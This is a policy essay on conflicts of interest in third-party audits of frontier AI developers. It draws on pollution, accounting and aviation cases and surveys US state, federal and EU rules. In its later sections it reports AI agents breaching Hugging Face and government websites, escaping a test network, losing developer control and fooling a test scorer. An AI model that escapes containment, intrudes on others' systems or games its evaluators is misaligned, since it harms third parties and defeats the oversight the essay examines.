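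Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so more honest firms signing up for the experiment can't explain the improvement. Better incentives evidently got rid of much of the bias in Gujarat, whatever its source, even though some psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

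About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

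Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It seldom took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. So honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear punishment.

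Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Their model also suggests that the reforms depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can profit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody repeats the measurements, auditors can take the higher fee without measuring accurately. The researchers also warn that two years is a short time and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

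In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The audited company can therefore no longer shop around for a lenient or cheap auditor.

India's 2025 national environmental audit rules copy only part of this. They provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial, family or earlier consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, and that they leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue.

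### Enron and what followed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, and the scandal also put Andersen out of business.

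Under the model, Andersen should have been honest, because it stood to lose the whole firm, which was worth more than any single client. Perhaps its staff thought exposure very unlikely. Or the partners who handled Enron may have gained personally from keeping the client, while the whole firm carried the risk. If so, a heavy penalty on an audit firm may do little unless it also reaches the people who write the reports.

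The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit oversight board, which decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. In the model's terms, the Act raised *p* and *L* and lowered *V*. It did little about *q*, because companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this.

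The effect of public inspection on the credibility of company accounts is harder to judge than the effect of the reform in Gujarat, because Congress changed several rules together and did not keep a randomly chosen group of American companies under the old ones. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, the cause might be the inspections, the limits on consulting, or the fear that Enron's collapse created among accountants.

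Credit ratings offer a more direct test of whether the size of the client matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The model would predict this pattern if *V* affects what an auditor reports, although the study was not an experiment.

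### Where the comparison with AI fails

A back-checker in Gujarat could go to the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant with the same kind of equipment. AI evaluators have nothing so dependable to measure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

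Two honest evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and nobody can base a bonus on which of them was right. A second team could still back-check the more routine parts of an audit by rerunning a sample of the tests, looking up the documents the first team relied on, and checking whether the report omits anything alarming from the notes. This would work better for questions of compliance than of adequacy.

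False reports about AI are also harder to expose than false reports about pollution, which leaves evidence in the river. A model that an auditor wrongly calls safe may cause no serious harm for years, because the dangerous behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. Even if it then causes a disaster, the auditor can say that she called the risk low, not zero. If *p* is small and hard to raise, penalties for false reports will do little to deter them, and it makes more sense to lower *q* and *V* so that the auditor has less to gain from a false report.

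The market for AI audits is also much smaller than the one in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment and an auditor who upset one plant had hundreds of other potential clients. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), and losing one of them would seriously hurt an auditor's business. On the other hand, news of a bad audit spreads quickly in a small market, and Duflo and colleagues think that concentrated markets give auditors better reasons to protect their reputations. They add that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough without a regulator.

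### What AI evaluators depend on

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Some of the new money may be for later years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but METR now seems to need staff more than money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that this collection of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

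The most obvious conflict of interest is a direct fee, like the one Anthropic pays Accenture. But Accenture could lose more than the fee by annoying Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture also sells Claude to its own clients and is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a government paid for the evaluation instead, most of this relationship would remain. Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's than to that of an auditor who does nothing else for the client.

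AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use instead of fees. When METR uses it to test a company's own model, that company is only covering a cost of the assessment. But METR also uses it for general research and engineering, which would become more expensive if a company withdrew the free use. This gives the company less leverage than a fee would, since METR could use its donations to buy much of the same service, though not access to unreleased models.

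METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run by TED, the conference organisation), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Packard, pooled charitable funds, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

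This rule does not cover outside investors in those companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to be able to trust the structure whatever the individuals intend.

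Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist but not that they changed any finding. A donor's stake would bias METR only if METR's staff expected the donor to stop giving after a critical report. Donors are less likely to do that than a company is to drop a consultant, since many people give to METR because they worry about AI. In May 2026 METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, which an evaluator controlled by Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to do. Donors who fear AI could also push evaluators the other way, by rewarding alarming reports. Naming donors and their large holdings in AI companies would take little effort and let readers judge both kinds of bias for themselves.

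Staff also link auditors to developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI for three years and told TIME that she was one of its most openly critical employees. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Former employees of a developer know where to look for problems, and very few people have the skills to audit one. But former employees may have friends there or hope to return, and Koivula and Tlaie add that they may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

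For non-profit evaluators, the strongest pressure is probably the wish to be invited back. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR, after investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, was looking into incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. METR can do this work only if the companies give it access, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their drafting. They received no fee, so *V* in their case was the chance to do the next investigation.

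Evaluators that depend on fees have the same worry about money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor would ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, thinks that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep the big companies happy. Freedman has a stake in this argument because Fathom has long campaigned for governments to license evaluators, but the model supports his view.

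### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each assessment. Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

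Bak-Coleman was not satisfied. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) goes through the standard and argues that its specific questions miss common conflicts:

- The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it. It does not cover someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is considering an offer.
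- AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator.
- The rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- They cannot deal with the hope of future access, and they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He gives real cases of some of these. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company's research, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both. Another person left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not include this. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that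 it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The job talks are a less damaging example than they first appear. Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed them even though no box on the form required it. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which he quotes in his first post, contains a broader test. Staff must imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover a pending job offer.

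But disclosure does not remove the conflict. A reader who learns that an evaluator was negotiating a job with Anthropic still doesn't know whether the negotiation influenced her. A general duty to disclose also lets each evaluator decide what counts as a conflict, whereas she would have to answer a specific question. The Forum could copy rules from other fields. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. When the two main American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator with a job offer from the developer could likewise answer technical questions and stay out of the conclusions.

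### Who else could pay, and who should choose?

Better disclosure helps readers discount a report. Reforms of funding and selection aim to make discounting less necessary.

| Remedy | How it reduces the conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | No single developer can stop an evaluator's pay | Developers might stop contributing or gain influence over the fund |
| Government funding | Developers have no say over the money | Evaluators depend on politicians, who may want the industry to grow quickly |
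| Assignment by a third party | A reputation for leniency no longer wins clients | There are few evaluators to choose from |
| Rotation | Each client is worth less, because the work will end anyway | Every new evaluator has to learn how the company works |

Koivula and Tlaie have made the most detailed proposal for a levy. AI companies would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. On 2025 figures, each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie say is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. The upper figure is more than three times what METR received in 2024, so the developers could afford to support several evaluators.

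One precedent for companies paying for their own inspection followed a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies, which now certify cars and medical devices. Companies can evidently pay for their own inspection without compromising it. But a boiler's owner had an obvious reason to find out whether it might explode, while an AI developer may gain from a fast release even if other people suffer much of the harm.

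How well a levy works also depends on who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to manage it, with advice from industry and civil society, but they suggest that the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, companies could threaten the fund as a single company can now threaten an evaluator, though they would have to act together to do much damage.

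Government funding avoids dependence on the audited company but can make the auditor dependent on a government instead. METR receives some money from Britain and the EU, but too little for either to control it easily. An evaluator that relied on one government for most of its budget would be easier to control, especially if that government saw AI as a race with other countries. Several governments could share the cost, or legislators could fix the budget for several years, so that no minister could cut it after an awkward report.

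Rotation has the weakest record of the four. Under Gujarat's old system no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years, yet auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant. Rotation does lower *V* in the model. If a client is worth $5 million a year and the auditor has one year left instead of four, *V* drops from $20 million to $5 million. But the company also picks the next auditor, and will favour one with a reputation for being easy to work with, which may explain the false reports. Koivula and Tlaie want rotation only alongside a fund that chooses the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, which would apply to an AI developer because it is at least as complicated as a bank.

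Assignment by a third party therefore looks like the most important of these changes, and it would work with either source of money. The assignment could not be as random as in Gujarat, because a specialist in model internals can't replace someone who audits board decisions. A fund or public body could still choose among the qualified evaluators for each task. The developer could object to a choice on security grounds, as long as someone else decided whether the objection was reasonable.

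None of the four would stop a developer from refusing to let evaluators in. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but a fund has no such power, even with plenty of money and a list of excellent evaluators. If companies can still refuse access, evaluators will still have a reason to keep them happy.

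## Should governments require, license or carry out the audits?

A government can order a developer to give auditors access, but governments disagree about how much of the checking to do themselves. The White House has asked companies to arrange their own audits. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, California will designate and register auditors, and the European Union has given its own officials the power to test models. Several of these rules have not yet taken effect.

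### The rules so far

The table is ordered from the least state involvement to the most. In the rows on California's SB 53, New York and Illinois, a "large developer" is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three states' laws in more detail.

| Rule | Covers | Standard | Who checks | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty | Start |
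|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | The company's controls work as intended | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | None | 29 September 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers | The company's own framework | The company; the attorney general can investigate | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model; the state gets incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
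| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | The company's own framework | The company; the attorney general can investigate | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | The company's own framework and the Act's publication rules | A private auditor whom the company hires | The public and the state see a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
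| California, SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's designation | State criteria for expertise, methods and independence | A state agency checks the auditors | The agency and the legislature get yearly reports on the auditors' methods | Loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of AI controls that state law requires | Rules on independence and reporting | The same agency checks the auditors | The audited company gets the audit report | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
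| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large and very large developers, under the bill's own definitions | An adequate framework, and compliance with it | A licensed verifier judges adequacy; an auditor certifies compliance | The Commerce Department gets reports on incidents and catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Legal duties to assess and reduce that risk | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
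| UK AI Security Institute | Developers who agree to take part | The institute's own tests | The institute | The developer; the public sees some results | None | 2023 |

The White House accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both.

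As written, this is close to the combination of internal and external audit that Schuett recommends. But each company picks its own outsider and sets the terms of access, and the accord doesn't oblige it to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies share no common auditor or testing method either. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company keep its promise by having someone test a safeguard, which is much less than an audit. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but President Trump prefers "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

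California and New York go further by making a developer's published framework legally binding, with fines for violations. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But neither state requires anyone to check whether a company follows its framework, so a violation may go unpunished unless an employee, a journalist or a group like the Midas Project notices it. These laws also give a company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, because a promise of "sufficient" safeguards is harder to break and harder to enforce than a numerical limit like xAI's rule on lying.

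### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks every year whether the company has followed its framework and met its duties to publish information. The auditor can see everything reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

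The auditor's report must explain whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

This would give an outsider the legal right to see much of the evidence missing from the disputes over OpenAI's and Google's models. An auditor could read the Safety Advisory Group's records on GPT-5.3-Codex or find out which model Deep Think was running on. But the auditor would mostly check compliance. The Act requires the company to describe its danger thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

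Under the Illinois Act, the company also chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. It is unclear whether a "financial interest" includes a joint business such as the one Accenture has with Anthropic. Even Gujarat's old rules for pollution audits, which failed badly, limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant and let the regulator disqualify inaccurate auditors. The Illinois Act does neither, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. However, the public can read the report in Illinois, so a careless auditor risks more embarrassment there.

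The company also redacts the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Even the state normally receives only the redacted copy. The public could therefore get a report as heavily redacted as METR's 11-week review of Anthropic.

The Illinois General Assembly protected staff who manage critical risks if they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues with authority, but it left the outside auditor off this list. An engineer who answers the auditor's questions frankly would be protected only if another law covered her. This is a serious weakness, given that OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked with outside investigators. Legislators could fix it by adding the auditor to the list.

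### How licensed verification would work

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety criteria. The most ambitious version is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would work roughly as follows:

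1. Congress sets a goal, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the testing methods open.
2. The Commerce Department publishes criteria for a licence, and private organisations apply.
3. A very large developer has a licensed IVO judge whether its framework would reduce the risk enough if the company followed it.
4. A third-party auditor separately certifies that the company does follow it.
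5. The government watches how well each IVO's judgements hold up, and can take away its licence.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, defends the division of work between steps 3 and 4 on the grounds that judging a framework's adequacy takes much rarer skills than checking compliance. The division would also close the largest gap in the Illinois law, since a company could no longer pass with a framework that demands too little. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the Act, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

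Supporters expect competition between IVOs to improve their methods. The danger is that IVOs will compete to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the model, answers that the government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work "does not hold up in the field". An IVO that approved a weak framework to please one client would therefore risk losing all its clients.

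The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO only if the government is likely enough to notice a bad approval. Suppose an IVO has five clients worth $20 million each, so losing its licence would cost it $100 million. If it has a 50% chance of losing a client whose framework it rejects, each rejection costs it $10 million on average. Approving a bad framework would cost it more than that only if the government had more than a 10% chance of catching the approval. Officials who re-examined one approval in five and recognised half of the bad ones would catch only 10%.

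Officials who waited for a disaster would probably do worse, because catastrophes are rare. Licensing can therefore stop competition on leniency only if the regulator also repeats some of the IVOs' work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Having the regulator assign IVOs to developers would help even more, but it would remove much of the competition that supporters value.

The government also needs a way to act on a bad finding. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would have the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier. This seems right, since an IVO might discover a serious flaw months before it poses an imminent danger.

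OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

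California has enacted a much weaker form of licensing. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, if someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the judge would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers strong reasons both to hire an IVO and to look for a lenient one. Legislators dropped it, and later dropped a plan for a new state commission, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

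The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state can suspend or end an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security. Designation could help a buyer or a court recognise a competent auditor, but no developer has to hire an IVO, so one with something to hide can choose not to.

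AB 1405 places requirements only on auditors, who must register before selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to AB 1405, METR or Apollo might have to register before reviewing whether a developer follows its own framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

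The register would let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the state could remove the worst auditors from it. But legislators weakened one of its rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. The remaining general rule on conflicts of interest might cover some other cases, but Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, for a similar gap.

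### Inspection by a public body

The EU comes closest to having public inspectors. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the Office uses them.

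The EU's Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must generally also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe enough or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it must still meet the Act's duties.

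An EU official who suspects that a framework is too weak can therefore test the model as well as check the paperwork. None of the American states has this way to judge adequacy. But the AI Act mainly concerns models placed on the EU market, and it is uncertain how far it covers a model used only inside a developer, such as the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. Illinois handles internal use better, because a large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it poses.

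The UK's AI Security Institute has technical staff who can test frontier models. In July it quickly discovered that agents had left its test network, which suggests that a government can hire people who understand these systems. But the institute, like METR, cannot make a developer cooperate.

### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to hire an independent auditor to test it for racial and sex bias each year, and to publish a summary of the results. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

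*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in hiring decisions, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does.

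The city did little to find out which. In a December 2025 report, New York State's comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Frontier AI should be easier to police. A company cannot easily hide that it earns more than $500 million a year, and so few companies will qualify that a missing report would be easy to notice. Illinois also requires large developers to register with the state, which will publish a list of them. But the comptroller's findings suggest that the contents of reports could get as little attention as missing reports did in New York. An Illinois official who only checks that each report has arrived would not know whether the auditor had done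 the work properly.

### Boeing's delegates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked on the FAA's behalf, and only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without action by the pilot. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

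A House committee that investigated the crashes published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegates who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA relied on these delegates to report problems, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

An IVO would be less vulnerable to this pressure because its staff would not work for the developer. The comparison fits the regulator more closely. If the Commerce Department leaves nearly all the technical work to IVOs, it may gradually lose the ability to tell a good assessment from a bad one. It would also learn about each new model mainly from people who depend on the developer for money and access.

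There are good reasons to delegate. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA did so, and the agency could never have hired enough engineers to check every part itself. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say in choosing the delegates and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. A government that licenses AI verifiers could likewise protect them from retaliation, and it needs enough experts of its own to decide a question itself when it doubts a verifier's answer.

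### California takes OpenAI to court

A law against unsafe conduct deters people only if someone enforces it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of dangerous models and the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

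IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the lawsuit's legal basis. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also asks the court to treat the company's testing as a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

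Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in June OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The company reported the losses of control itself, and nobody has independently confirmed that each was a cyberattack.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

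Both claims rest on general laws that are much older than SB 53. One reason may be that the new frontier laws define a serious incident too narrowly for this case. Illinois's definitions are nearly identical to California's, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the Illinois law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling a test's scorer qualifies as that kind of deception.

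Bonta wants the court to order secure test environments and monitoring, and to fine OpenAI $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fine would be $200,000 for each defendant. The court might count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to change its testing could cost OpenAI much more than the fine.

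The suit is evidence that a determined official can act without a special audit law. It also shows how much he depends on others to find the facts. Hugging Face announced the attack, outside investigators explained the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI supplied the count of 80 incidents. Bonta argues that the extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some merit even if OpenAI broke the law. A company that reports 80 incidents is an easier target than one that keeps no count, so a state that relies on voluntary disclosure may discourage companies from looking carefully for incidents. Compulsory audits would reduce this problem because an auditor could find the incidents at every large developer and criticise a company for not counting them.

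### Can governments do this well?

Many objections to state oversight are about competence. Very few people can audit a frontier developer, and governments have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. Oversight is expensive even when private auditors do the work. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an early version of the auditor register at $5 million to $10 million a year. A register could also worsen the shortage of auditors if small specialist teams found joining too much trouble. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the requirements, which could favour accounting firms over people who know more about AI.

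The scarcity of experts is a better argument against a large public inspectorate than against requiring audits. A few government experts could re-examine a sample of private auditors' work and take over the hardest cases. California's attorney general planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A small team of such people could read the reports that a handful of developers publish each year, but could not test every model.

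Even competent officials may start to favour the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. They may hope to work for a developer later, or spend so much time with its staff that they come to share its view. The industry can also influence the rules from the start. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on its standards that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The state could hardly write technical standards without asking people who build the technology. OpenAI's support for federal audits is weak evidence of capture, because a company might support them because it wants to get rid of conflicting state laws, wants to burden rivals, or thinks they are a good idea.

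Developers can capture a public inspector at least as easily as a private one, so having government carry out the audits does not solve the problem of capture. It helps more to have several people who can contradict each other. If the public can read an auditor's report, a second team can repeat part of the audit, and more than one attorney general can act on the report, a developer has to win over all of them.

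The cost to smaller developers is a less serious problem under the present laws, which exempt them. A $10 million audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the act would cover only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Cost is a stronger objection in the EU, where the training compute threshold is ten times lower and there is no minimum revenue.

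The exemptions create the opposite risk. Illinois bases its audit threshold on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train an extremely dangerous model without having to be audited. Franklin says the federal bill would tie coverage to spending on AI research and development, which is a better guide to what a company might build.

Large developers also have objections. Some in the industry called the audits in an earlier draft of the federal package "aggressive" and disliked having to share data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Secure rooms and limits on copying would resolve most of the concern about sharing data, and Illinois lets companies insist on both.

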